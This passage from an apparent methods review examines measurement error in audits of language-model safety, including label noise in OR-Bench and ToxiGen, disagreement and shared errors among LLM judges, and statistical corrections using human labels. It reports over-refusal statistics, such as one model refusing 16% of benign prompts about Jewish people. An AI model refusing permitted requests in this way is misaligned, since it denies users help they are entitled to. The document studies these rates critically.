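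To build *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write toxic prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound dangerous. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. The vote passed 16% of the prompts that experts labeled toxic and rejected 4% of those they labeled safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. At that rate, about 1,450 of the audit's 80,359 prompts labeled benign would be toxic, more than twice the 655 prompts in its toxic set.

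The comparison between groups relies mainly on ToxiGen, which has the weakest labels. To build *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a few toxic or benign sentences about a group and had it write another. The new sentence took the label of its examples, regardless of what it said. Human raters checked 8,960 of these texts. They judged 58% to 67% of the texts labelled toxic to be toxic, depending on how GPT-3 had generated them, and 90% to 93% of those labelled benign to be harmless. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) relabelled part of the dataset in *Something Just Like TRuST* and also described its original labels as particularly noisy. The audit's almost even split of 125,672 toxic and 125,279 benign texts suggests that it used those original labels.

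Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately generated about as many toxic as benign texts for each group. This is the main reason the share of texts labeled toxic varies so little between groups, from 48.0% to 50.9% by their counts. The first bracket in the formula for Δ is therefore close to zero for every group, and the adjustment changes little.

The signs of the gaps also raise doubts about the labels. For physical disability, Δ is 1.16 in Llama-3-8B but -0.12 in Gemma-2-9B. Both models received the same prompts, so the first bracket is the same for both, and the second must be positive for one model and negative for the other. One of the models, presumably Gemma, therefore refused "benign" texts about physical disability more often than "toxic" ones. Wrong labels could explain this, or Gemma may answer hateful statements by disputing them, which the judge counts as safe compliance.

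### How wrong labels bias the adjustment

Suppose a model refuses 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they concern. Groups A and B have the same number of prompts, but 70% of A's are toxic and only 30% of B's. Real data can be this uneven. When people labelled texts for Atil and colleagues, they marked 75% of those about Black people as toxic and 33% of those about Native Americans. In the example, the model refuses 29.5% of A's prompts and 15.5% of B's, a raw difference of 14 points. Half of all prompts are toxic, so if the labels are correct, adjusting both groups to that share gives each a refusal rate of 22.5%.

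Now suppose the scorer labels 20% of A's benign prompts as toxic, perhaps because they name the group. The toxic label then covers 76% of A's prompts, and the model refuses

(0.70 × 40% + 0.06 × 5%) / 0.76 = 37.2%

of them. Across both groups, 53% of prompts now have the toxic label. The adjusted rates are

A: 0.53 × 37.2% + 0.47 × 5% = 22.1%

B: 0.53 × 40% + 0.47 × 5% = 23.6%.

The adjustment removes the raw difference but creates a false gap of about 1.5 points in the other direction. A researcher might conclude that the model protects group A slightly less, even though it treats the two groups identically.

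| Benign prompts mislabelled as toxic | Adjusted rate for A | Adjusted rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% of A's | 22.1% | 23.6% |
| 20% of B's | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| 20% of both groups' | 24.3% | 19.3% |

In the last row, where the scorer is equally bad for both groups, about 5 of the original 14 points remain. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) cites work by Ogburn and VanderWeele showing that adjusting for a misclassified confounder leaves the estimate biased towards the unadjusted one. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, show that adjusting is still better than not adjusting in many realistic settings. These results apply to errors that don't depend on the group, but toxicity scorers often do worse on some groups. In Atil and colleagues' tests, accuracy ranged from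 41% to 100% depending on the model and the group, although some groups had only a handful of test texts.

The bias grows if the scorer and the model react to the same words. If the benign prompts that the scorer mislabels include every benign prompt about A that the model refuses, A's adjusted rate falls to 20.6%, which doubles the false gap to 3 points. The over-refusal rate for A falls from 5% to zero, because every wrongly refused prompt now counts as toxic.

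A mild version of this could occur in OR-Bench, because one of the three voting models, Llama-3-70B, is closely related to several models in the audit. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may favour the models that voted, but they expect the effect to be small because judging a prompt and refusing it are different abilities. One of their results supports this, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also voted and still refused 88% of a harder subset of the safe prompts.

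Having equal numbers of toxic and benign labels doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half of each group's prompts are labeled toxic, as in ToxiGen, but 75% of A's "toxic" prompts are actually toxic, compared with only 50% of B's. In both groups, 8% of the "benign" prompts are toxic. With the same refusal rates as before, the model's refusal rate is over 4 percentage points higher for A than for B. Δ is zero for both groups, so the adjustment doesn't change this false difference.

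A better design doesn't need toxicity labels. Haq and Saldías gave their models identical prompts under every user identity, so the prompts for one identity could not be more toxic than those for another. To compare groups that the prompts are about, researchers could do much the same by changing only the group's name in a fixed set of prompts.

### What the audit found about groups

The harmful compliance rate needs no adjustment for toxicity, because it covers only toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models are substantially more vulnerable to attacks on disabled people. Most of the support comes from one model, Airavata, which responded unsafely to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability. Neither disability category has the highest rate of the 13 groups in any other model, apart from a four-way tie at 0.03% in Qwen-2-7B. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rate is lowest for mental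 disability (0.05%) and highest for Jewish people (0.59%).

There is better evidence that models are oversensitive to some groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.61% of all benign prompts in ToxiGen. Mislabelling could explain part of the difference if more of the "benign" prompts about Jewish people are hateful. But *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which used only harmful prompts, also found that every model it tested refused most often when the religious group was Jews or Muslims.

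### How much depends on the judge

The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, they gave rates of 8.61% and 8.71%. They agreed much less on harmful compliance, with a correlation of 0.356. For the same model, the Llama judge gave a rate of 0.11% and the Qwen judge gave 1.12%, or roughly 140 and 1,400 unsafe responses. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the judges disagreed mostly about responses with disclaimers or indirect help. Even the close agreement on refusals doesn't prove the labels are right, since two LLM judges can make the same mistakes.

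The main judge also graded models from its own family, including itself. The tenfold difference for Llama-3.1-8B could mean that the Llama judge is lenient towards Llama models, or that the Qwen judge is strict with every model. Comparing the two judges' ratings of Qwen models would help to distinguish these explanations, because the Qwen judge should be the more lenient one with them if each judge favours its own family. The audit's tables of rates appear to come only from the Llama judge, so they don't allow this comparison. However, the Llama judge found even less harmful compliance in Qwen models than in Llama models, which counts against strong favouritism.

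The judge reads the user's prompt along with the response, so a hateful prompt could influence how it labels a harmless answer. Its instructions also require it to count a response that corrects a harmful premise as safe compliance. Reuter and Schulze counted such replies from ChatGPT as refusals, so the two studies would report different refusal rates for the same responses.

A judge's errors can also change the size of the difference between models. Röttger and colleagues used three methods to measure refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The table combines full and partial refusals for two of their models, one of them Mistral with an added safety instruction.

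| Method | Mistral | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 96.5% | 99.5% | 3 points |
| Phrase search | 67% | 96% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 as judge | 68.5% | 88% | 19.5 points |

All three methods put GPT-4 ahead, but the automated results make Mistral look far less safe. GPT-4 refused to label 11 responses that Mistral gave without the safety instruction because they were so harmful. Röttger and colleagues counted these as compliance. If they had dropped them as missing data, the least safe model would have looked safer.

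The best judge depends on the purpose. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared two judges on 100 human-labelled responses. GPT-5.3 did slightly better on the most basic level of labels, while GPT-5.5 was better at identifying the reasons a model gave for refusing.

### A human check that doesn't add up

To find out which judge was more accurate, one of the audit's two authors inspected 50 "disagreement cases" from XSTest. The human label matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases and each case has one correct label, because the matches could then total no more than 50. They total 88, so both judges must have matched the human label in at least 38 cases.

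The sample may have included cases in which the judges agreed, in which case the figures would be ordinary accuracy rates of 94% and 82%. Or the judges may have disagreed about whether a response was a refusal or safe compliance, while the human check only separated safe from unsafe responses. Both judges could then count as correct, and the figures would be uninformative about refusals.

The audit also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to sample. That result covers 1,998 responses, about a fifth of the total, so the sampled disagreements may come from the rest. Perfect agreement would still be surprising, because pairs of people in Röttger and colleagues' study agreed on 94% to 98% of responses, depending on the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard matched the majority of three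 people on 89.5% of responses.

Other details are also unclear. The audit describes 21 models, but its main table lists 22, and the number of OR-Bench responses in the comparison of judges is exactly 23 times the number of prompts. The XSTest rates are all multiples of 1/450, although only 250 of its prompts are safe. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450, Llama-3-8B's reported over-refusal rate of 4.22% represents 19 refusals, and the correct rate is 19/250, or 7.6%.

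### Why one judge need not create a correlation

The same judge scored both over-refusal and harmful compliance, yet the two rates are almost uncorrelated across models (-0.032). Using the same judge for two measures therefore doesn't always make them correlate.

The separate prompt sets help explain this. If both rates came from responses to the same toxic prompts, they would be linked automatically, because a response labelled as a refusal can't also be labelled unsafe. Whenever the judge switched a borderline response from one label to the other, one rate would rise and the other would fall. In the audit, over-refusal is measured on benign prompts and harmful compliance on toxic ones, so mislabelling one response affects only one rate. The judge can still create a correlation if a particular model's style leads it to mislabel responses in both sets, for example by labelling long disclaimers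 as refusals.

Al Hasan and Biswas go further and conclude that over-refusal and harmful compliance are effectively independent, but their data don't establish this. The reported correlation matches the OR-Bench results, but with 21 models it is compatible with a true value from about -0.46 to 0.41. It also depends heavily on Airavata, which refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the table is -0.38, which would suggest that models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to be somewhat safer. Cui and colleagues' results would predict a correlation in this direction, since they found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing safe prompts and refusing toxic ones.

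On ToxiGen, the correlation in the same table is 0.72, or 0.43 without Airavata, so models that refused more benign prompts also tended to comply harmfully more often. Weaker models may do both because they understand the prompts less well. The judge could also contribute to the correlation. ToxiGen's prompts are mostly statements with no request to accept or decline, so the judge might count an incoherent reply as evasion or as agreement. People could test this by labelling a random sample of replies from Airavata and the other models with high rates on both measures.

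## Checks that tell a finding from a product of the scorer

A team that finds a correlation between toxic prompts and toxic replies can test whether the scorer produced it, but most studies test very little. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. The researchers compared the model's labels with another measure of the same construct in 38 tasks and reported no validation in eight. Even the usual comparison examines one construct at a time, so it can't show whether the errors in two scores are correlated.

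### Scoring the two sides with different tools

The easiest check is to rate the prompts with one scorer and the replies with another. Suppose scorer A rates both, and its ratings of the prompts and replies have a correlation of 0.45. The team then has a second scorer, B, rate all the same texts. The team can put the results in a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between several properties, each measured by several methods. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced this kind of table in 1959.

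| | A's prompt scores | A's reply scores | B's prompt scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reply scores | 0.45 | | |
| B's prompt scores | 0.70 | 0.14 | |
| B's reply scores | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Campbell and Fiske required two measures of the same property to correlate clearly above zero. They also required that correlation to be higher than any correlation between measures of different properties, whether or not those measures used the same method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to the personality traits of simulated users, with an LLM judge supplying some of the scores. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first criterion, but only 68% met all the criteria.

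The invented table meets all of these conditions, since 0.70 is its highest value. This shows that the scorers can distinguish a prompt's toxicity from its reply's, but it doesn't show that the 0.45 correlation is real. To check that, the team should compare it with 0.15 and 0.14, the correlations when a different scorer rates each side, which are about two thirds lower.

The correlation that remains is probably too low, because random errors in both scorers weaken it. To correct for this, let ρ be the true correlation between the toxicity of prompts and replies. Let a₁ and a₂ be the correlations of A's and B's prompt scores with the prompts' true toxicity, and b₁ and b₂ the same for replies. If the scorers' errors are unrelated to true toxicity and to each other's errors, then

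A's prompt scores with B's reply scores: a₁ρb₂ = 0.15

B's prompt scores with A's reply scores: a₂ρb₁ = 0.14

A's prompt scores with B's prompt scores: a₁a₂ = 0.70

A's reply scores with B's reply scores: b₁b₂ = 0.70.

Multiplying the first two lines gives ρ²(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂) = 0.15 × 0.14. Therefore

ρ = √(0.15 × 0.14) / √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.145 / 0.70 = 0.21.

The formula doesn't use the 0.45, so it still works if A's errors on a prompt and its reply are related, but it needs a fairly large sample. With 200 pairs, the 0.15 and the 0.14 would each have a standard error of about 0.07.

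### If the two scorers share errors

The estimate of 0.21 depends on A and B making independent mistakes, and the table gives a reason to doubt that they do. If the two scorers are equally accurate, true toxicity explains 0.70 of the variance of each score and contributes 0.70 × 0.21 ≈ 0.145 to A's correlation of 0.45. A's own errors would have to contribute the other 0.305. But errors make up only 0.30 of each score's variance, so they could contribute at most 0.30, even if A made the same error on every prompt and its reply. The small excess could be due to chance. If it isn't, either A is less accurate than B or the two scorers share errors.

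Errors shared by A and B can make the estimate too low or too high. If A and B overrate the same prompts, the 0.70 is too high, which makes the estimate too low. If swear words make A overrate prompts and B overrate replies, the 0.15 is too high, which makes the estimate too high.

If the scorers' errors on the same text correlate at 0.56, true toxicity explains only 32% of the variance of each score, because 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.56 = 0.70. The true correlation between prompt and reply toxicity then depends on whether one scorer's errors on prompts are related to the other's errors on replies. If they are unrelated, the true correlation is 0.145 / 0.32, or about 0.46. If they correlate at 0.2, they contribute 0.136 of the 0.145, and the true correlation is only about 0.03. The same table is therefore compatible with anything from almost no relationship to one as strong as A reported.

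To find out which is closer, the team can have people label the prompt and the reply in a random sample of pairs. The team can subtract these labels from the scores to get each scorer's errors, then correlate A's errors on prompts with B's errors on replies. Different people should label the prompts and the replies, so that one person's habits don't affect both sets of labels.

### How alike the errors of LLM judges are

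The 0.56 is a measured value. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated LLM judges' errors were when they chose the better of two replies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges decide whether one statement follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

| Judges | Test | Average error correlation |
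|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | RewardBench | 0.21 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | Whether one statement follows from another | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 |
| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF, on safety | 0.60 |
| A leading model paired with a small open one | RewardBench | 0.07 |

A standard formula converts these correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

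n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Using judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are more accurate. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A different kind of tool may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLM judges and a cheaper alternative called decision models. Pairing a strong judge with a small open model gave the most independent errors, but the small models are much less accurate.

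Shared training is a likely cause. Companies train their models on much the same web text and tune them by similar methods, so the models can learn the same wrong associations. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate teaching from transcripts of primary school lessons. The models agreed more with one another than with trained human observers. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting how much pupils learned, and combining the models made the predictions worse. Hardy and Kim attribute much of this to common training data, but did not test this by varying the data. Hossain and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the cause.

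Some shared "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the texts. Every judge will appear 92% accurate, about the same as the three leading models on RewardBench, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.46. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is better evidence of a real effect because the labels came from 100 people per text. Text difficulty doesn't explain that correlation either, since the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among texts of similar difficulty.

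Judges can also agree because they share a definition that differs from the researcher's. All four of Wang and Song's judges misclassified the same 26 test sentences, compared with about three expected by chance. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of groups that the benchmark does not count as protected, so the judges were applying a broader definition of hate speech. For a study that needs the narrower definition, these are still shared errors.

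Adding judges doesn't remove an error they all make. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a method that treats such judgements as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label.

### Human labels for both sides of the same items

The most informative check is to have people label both texts in a random sample of pairs without seeing the scores. The team then calculates the correlation on those pairs, once from the human labels and once from the scores. Gautheron and colleagues used this check to show that a correlation of 0.39 between children's voices was really -0.01.

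If the correlation computed from human labels matches the one computed from the scorer's labels, the scorer's errors probably didn't create it. If the human-label correlation is much lower, the errors probably did, provided that the human labels are reliable enough. Neither outcome rules out confounding or selection by score.

The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the answer must be. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 pairs. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.45 from 0.15, but not to rule out small effects such as the 7-point false gap in the example of prompts that name a group. If 10% of prompts and 10% of replies are toxic, the standard error of such a gap is 5 points with 400 pairs and 2 points with 2,500.

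A measure of the scorer's consistency can't replace these labels, because it may not reveal the scorer's mistakes. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten points. A common measure of internal consistency was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231), even though the judge was wrong about 4.7% of the points.

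Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows what a study can miss if it relies only on LLMs. Each of the 25 models answered a questionnaire about its own behavior 30 times and replied to 20 ordinary prompts five times each. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits. Contreras used the human ratings as the main standard.

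One trait was responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request). The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Without the human ratings, the models would have seemed to describe themselves fairly accurately. Validating the judges in the usual way would not have revealed the problem, because judges and people agreed reasonably well, at 0.59.

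With only 25 models, the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.04, before correcting for testing several traits). The results are also compatible with self-descriptions, judges and people all measuring the same thing with different amounts of error. The evidence is stronger that self-descriptions correlate only weakly with human ratings. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was 0.09, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.18. Contreras recommends validating judges of abstract traits against people rather than other LLM-based measures.

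### What human labels can get wrong

People often disagree about toxicity and regard, and random disagreement weakens the measured correlation. If the reliability of the labels is h for prompts and k for replies, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by √(hk). With a reliability of 0.5 on both sides, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as about 0.1. Averaging three raters per text would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the measured correlation to 0.16. A low correlation in human labels is therefore evidence against the scorer only if it stays low after the team corrects for this disagreement.

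Some disagreement between annotators is systematic. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which collected safety labels in Southeast Asia, annotators disagreed more about culturally specific texts than about general ones. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, so a team studying such subjects should also report results separately for different groups of annotators.

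The more serious problem is a bias that most raters share. If a swear word or a dialect makes people overrate both a prompt and its reply, their labels will contain the same false correlation as the scorer's. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine LLM judges' labels were. But the labels were checked against the majority view of the same pool of annotators, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. Masking group names, as Sheng and colleagues did, removes one known cause of shared bias.

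### Changing only a group name or a swear word

To test a cue, the team changes one word and scores the text again. In Wang and Song's matched sentences, swapping the group changed at least one of Hy4 Preview's verdicts on 10.5% of the hateful templates, but only 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

The size of the change also indicates how much of a correlation the cue could explain. Suppose adding a group's name raises the toxicity score of both prompts and replies by 0.1, and half the exchanges contain the name in both texts and half in neither. If the name is unrelated to true toxicity, the formula for a common cue gives a false covariance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0025. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, that is a correlation of about 0.06, so the name could explain only a small part of a correlation of 0.45.

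A scorer that called every text harmless would pass this test, because its score wouldn't change with the name. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore tested whether judges also respond when the meaning changes. They studied scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some edits altered only the style, while others made the claim broader or more certain, for instance by removing the word "may". Three people, rather than an LLM, decided whether each edit made the claim stronger.

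The seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the real ones. Even the most sensitive judge missed 44% of the real changes. The judges were scoring overclaiming, so the figures may not apply to toxicity, but the design does. A team could pair each change of group name with an edit that makes a hateful sentence harmless, and require the scorer to keep its verdict after the first edit and change it after the second.

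People also need to confirm that a supposedly neutral edit is neutral. Chen and colleagues discarded two kinds of edit that only lengthened a sentence, because the annotators could not agree whether the meaning had changed. Replacing a swear word or a group's name can also change how insulting a sentence is. The test covers only the words that someone thought to change, so it can miss cues such as dialect or topic.

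### Pairing prompts with replies to other prompts

Another check is to shuffle the replies within each topic, so that each prompt is paired with a reply the model gave to a different prompt. The prompt can't have influenced that reply, so any correlation between their scores must have another source. This check needs no new labels.

Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for the real pairs and 0.40 for the shuffled ones. Then most of the 0.45 comes from the topic. Either some topics make both people and models write angrily, or the scorer overrates the anger in texts on those topics. The check can't distinguish between these explanations. If the shuffled correlation were close to zero instead, neither would explain much of the 0.45.

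A correlation near zero after shuffling doesn't rule out the scorer as the cause, because shuffling also separates each prompt from the words that its own reply copied. In the example of prompts that name a group, shuffling all the replies would remove the false 7-point gap, and the team might conclude that the gap was a real effect. Shuffling separately within the pairs that name a group and within those that don't would preserve the whole gap and reveal its cause. The team should therefore match replies on suspected cues as well as on topic.

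### Hiding the prompt from whoever scores the reply

To find out whether a hateful prompt influences an LLM judge's rating of the reply, the team scores the replies again without the prompts. Tasawong and colleagues ran this check with LlamaGuard-3 8B. It labelled 4% of safe replies to harmful prompts as harmful when given the prompts, and 1% when given only the replies. Scoring with the prompts would therefore suggest that harmful prompts sometimes produce harmful replies, even if every reply in a study were safe.

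This kind of error matters because most replies to harmful prompts are safe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 exchanges with seven models, and a single LLM judge labelled at least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts as safe. A scorer that relied heavily on the prompt would be wrong about most of those replies, though the 93% depends on the judge's accuracy.

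Hiding the prompt can cause rating errors, because some replies make sense only in context. "Yes, they all deserve it" is harmless in answer to a question about a pay rise for nurses. In Tasawong and colleagues' test, hiding the prompt raised the share of harmful exchanges in which LlamaGuard recognised the prompt as harmful but called the reply safe, from 16% to 26%. A drop in the correlation may therefore mean that the scorer no longer relies on the prompt, or that it now misses harmful replies. Human labels for the replies whose rating changed would show which.

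Hiding the prompt from the judge works better for scoring toxicity than refusal, because a judge may need to see the request to tell whether the reply fulfils it. It also doesn't help when the reply quotes the prompt or when the same word appears in both texts.

### Why a study need not run every check

Human labels often cost less than researchers assume. Labelling 400 pairs with three raters per text requires 2,400 ratings. At half a minute each and the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid, that costs $360. Contreras paid raters about $378 in total. Cost is a stronger objection for long conversations, specialist subjects and less widely spoken languages. Tasawong and colleagues left out several countries because they could not find qualified annotators. Reading hateful texts can also distress raters.

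Even when people disagree widely about toxicity and regard, their judgements are the relevant evidence, because both constructs are defined by how readers react. The disagreement is a reason to use more raters and report how they differed, not to rely on a scorer that was itself trained on people's labels.

Some effects are too large to result from scorer error alone. Suppose a scorer's ratings correlate with true toxicity at 0.9, for both prompts and replies, and its errors are unrelated to true toxicity. Errors then account for 19% of the variance of each score and can add at most 0.19 to a correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.60, the true one is at least (0.60 - 0.19) / 0.81, or about 0.51. The drop in refusals between generations of Llama models is also too large to result from scorer error alone.

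Requiring a finding to pass every check would also cause false alarms. If a sound finding has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent checks, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Researchers should choose the checks that address the most plausible errors and decide in advance what result would change their conclusion.

### A minimum for a small study

A team with little money should have people label both texts in about 200 random pairs, with different raters for prompts and replies. The raters should not see the classifier's scores, and those who rate toxicity in the replies should see the prompt only when the reply makes no sense without it. About 200 pairs are enough to detect a correlation that is mostly false, such as a measured 0.45 when the true value is 0.15, but not to establish whether a correlation of 0.15 is real. The team can also use the labels to correct its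 estimate.

Two further checks need no human labels. The team can rescore one side with a different kind of scorer and shuffle the replies among prompts that share a topic and any suspected cue. If the study makes claims about particular groups, the team should also change the group's name in a few dozen texts. If the team can run only one check, it should choose the human labels, because they can reveal errors that both scorers share.

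## Correcting estimates with human labels

Human labels can reveal a scorer's errors and help correct an estimate for them. Suppose a scorer flags 12% of a model's 10,000 replies as toxic, and people label a random 400 of them. In the 400, the scorer flags 12.5% and the people flag 8%, so the scorer overstates the rate by 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 7.5%.

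Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For a mean or a rate, the corrected estimate is

mean score in the full data - mean of (score - human label) in the labelled sample.

They call the second term the rectifier. It measures how far the scores are off on average, whatever the reason, so the method needs no assumptions about how the scorer works. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

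1.96 × √(Var(score - label) / n + Var(score) / N),

where n is the number of labelled replies and N the much larger number of scored ones.

The labelled replies must be a random sample because the rectifier has to match the scorer's average error in the full data. If people labelled only flagged replies and agreed with 52% of the flags, the team might estimate that 52% of 12%, or 6.2%, of all replies are toxic. That estimate would leave out every toxic reply that the scorer missed. The team can sample some replies at a higher rate than others, as in Welbl and colleagues' human check, if it knows the rates and weights the labels accordingly.

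The labels must also come from the replies under study, since a scorer may err differently on another model's output. The team shouldn't use the 400 labels to train the scorer or to improve a judge's instructions. If it did, the scorer would probably score those replies more accurately than the rest, and the rectifier would be too small.

### When the scorer adds little

Correcting a poor scorer's estimate with human labels may be no more precise than using the human labels alone. Suppose people agree with 26 of the scorer's 50 flags in the sample and find six toxic replies it missed. The interval around the corrected estimate of 7.5% is then about 2.7 points either way, the same as for the 8% estimate from the human labels alone. With a worse scorer, the interval around the corrected estimate would be wider.

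*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the scores. The corrected estimate can be rewritten as

8% + λ × (12% - 12.5%).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 7.75% with an interval of about ±2.1 percentage points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the scores reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between scores and labels. R² is 0.38 in this example, so the 400 labels combined with the scores give about the same precision as 640 labels alone.

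Putting the weight in the wrong place can leave some of the scorer's bias in the estimate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version in which λ multiplies the rectifier instead, so λ = 0 means using the scores without correction. With λ = 0.5, that version would give 12 - 0.5 × 4.5 = 9.75%, because it removes only half of the bias.

### From a rate to a regression coefficient

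The same subtraction works for the difference between two conditions. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the 10,000 prompts contained an insult, and some replies quote the insult to object to it.

| Replies flagged | Prompt with insult | Prompt without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the scorer, all 10,000 | 16% | 8% | 8 points |
| By the scorer, labelled 400 | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| By people, labelled 400 | 9% | 7% | 2 points |

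In the labelled sample, the scorer overstates the effect of the insult by 7 points, so the corrected effect is 8 - 7 = 1 point. The overall rates are the same as before, but the correction is much larger relative to the estimate because the scorer's errors are concentrated in one condition. With about 200 labelled replies per condition, the interval extends about 5 points either way. The team can rule out an effect of 8 points, but it can't tell whether there is any effect.

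For regressions in general, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that the coefficients are the values that make a certain average zero. In a linear regression, it is the average of each explanatory variable multiplied by the prediction error. If g stands for the quantity being averaged, the corrected coefficients solve

mean of g(scores) in the full data + mean of [g(human labels) - g(scores)] in the labelled sample = 0.

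This also covers logistic regression. In their set-up, the scorer supplies only the outcome, and the explanatory variables are known exactly.

### Maximum likelihood adjustment

TeBlunthuis and colleagues take a different approach, which models the scorer's errors explicitly. When the scorer measures an explanatory variable, their method combines three models:

- The main model is the regression of interest, for example how the probability that a comment discloses an identity depends on its true toxicity and its likes.
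- The error model gives the probability that the scorer flags a comment, given its true toxicity, the outcome and the other variables.
- The exposure model gives the probability that a comment is truly toxic.

For a comment with a human label, the likelihood is the product of the three probabilities. For any other comment, the method calculates this product twice, once as if the comment were toxic and once as if it were harmless, and adds the results. It then estimates the three models together by finding the coefficients that make all the data most probable. When the scorer measures the outcome, the main model already gives the probability of toxicity, so there is no exposure model.

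In the earlier example of prompts that name a group, the scorer correctly flags 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all such texts and wrongly flags 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, so a flagged text that names a group has only a 25% chance of being toxic. For a flagged text that names no group, the chance is 67%. An ordinary regression would count both texts as toxic. The method in effect weights unlabelled flagged texts by these probabilities, adjusted using the outcome. This works only if the error model includes whether a text names a group.

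TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulations. The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 observations, 100 to 400 human labels and a classifier that was 72% to 74% accurate. Regression calibration predicts the true label from the score and the other known variables, then uses that prediction in the regression. Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels at random many times and pools the results. The pseudo-likelihood method uses only summary error rates, such as precision and recall. The table shows which methods gave estimates centred on the true value.

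| Method | Random error in a predictor | Systematic error in a predictor | Random error in the outcome | Systematic error in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper's summary says that multiple imputation handles random error in the outcome, but in the simulation its estimates were biased and did not improve with more labels. This is probably because the method assumes normally distributed data, and yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed.

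Maximum likelihood adjustment has weaknesses too. When errors in the outcome were random and there were few labels, its confidence intervals were inaccurate. When those errors were systematic, it did much better than the human labels alone only if the dataset was large. It also works less well if the error model omits a variable that affects the classifier, and it assumes the human labels are correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the human labels first and to use a classifier only if those labels can't answer the question.

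### Error on both sides

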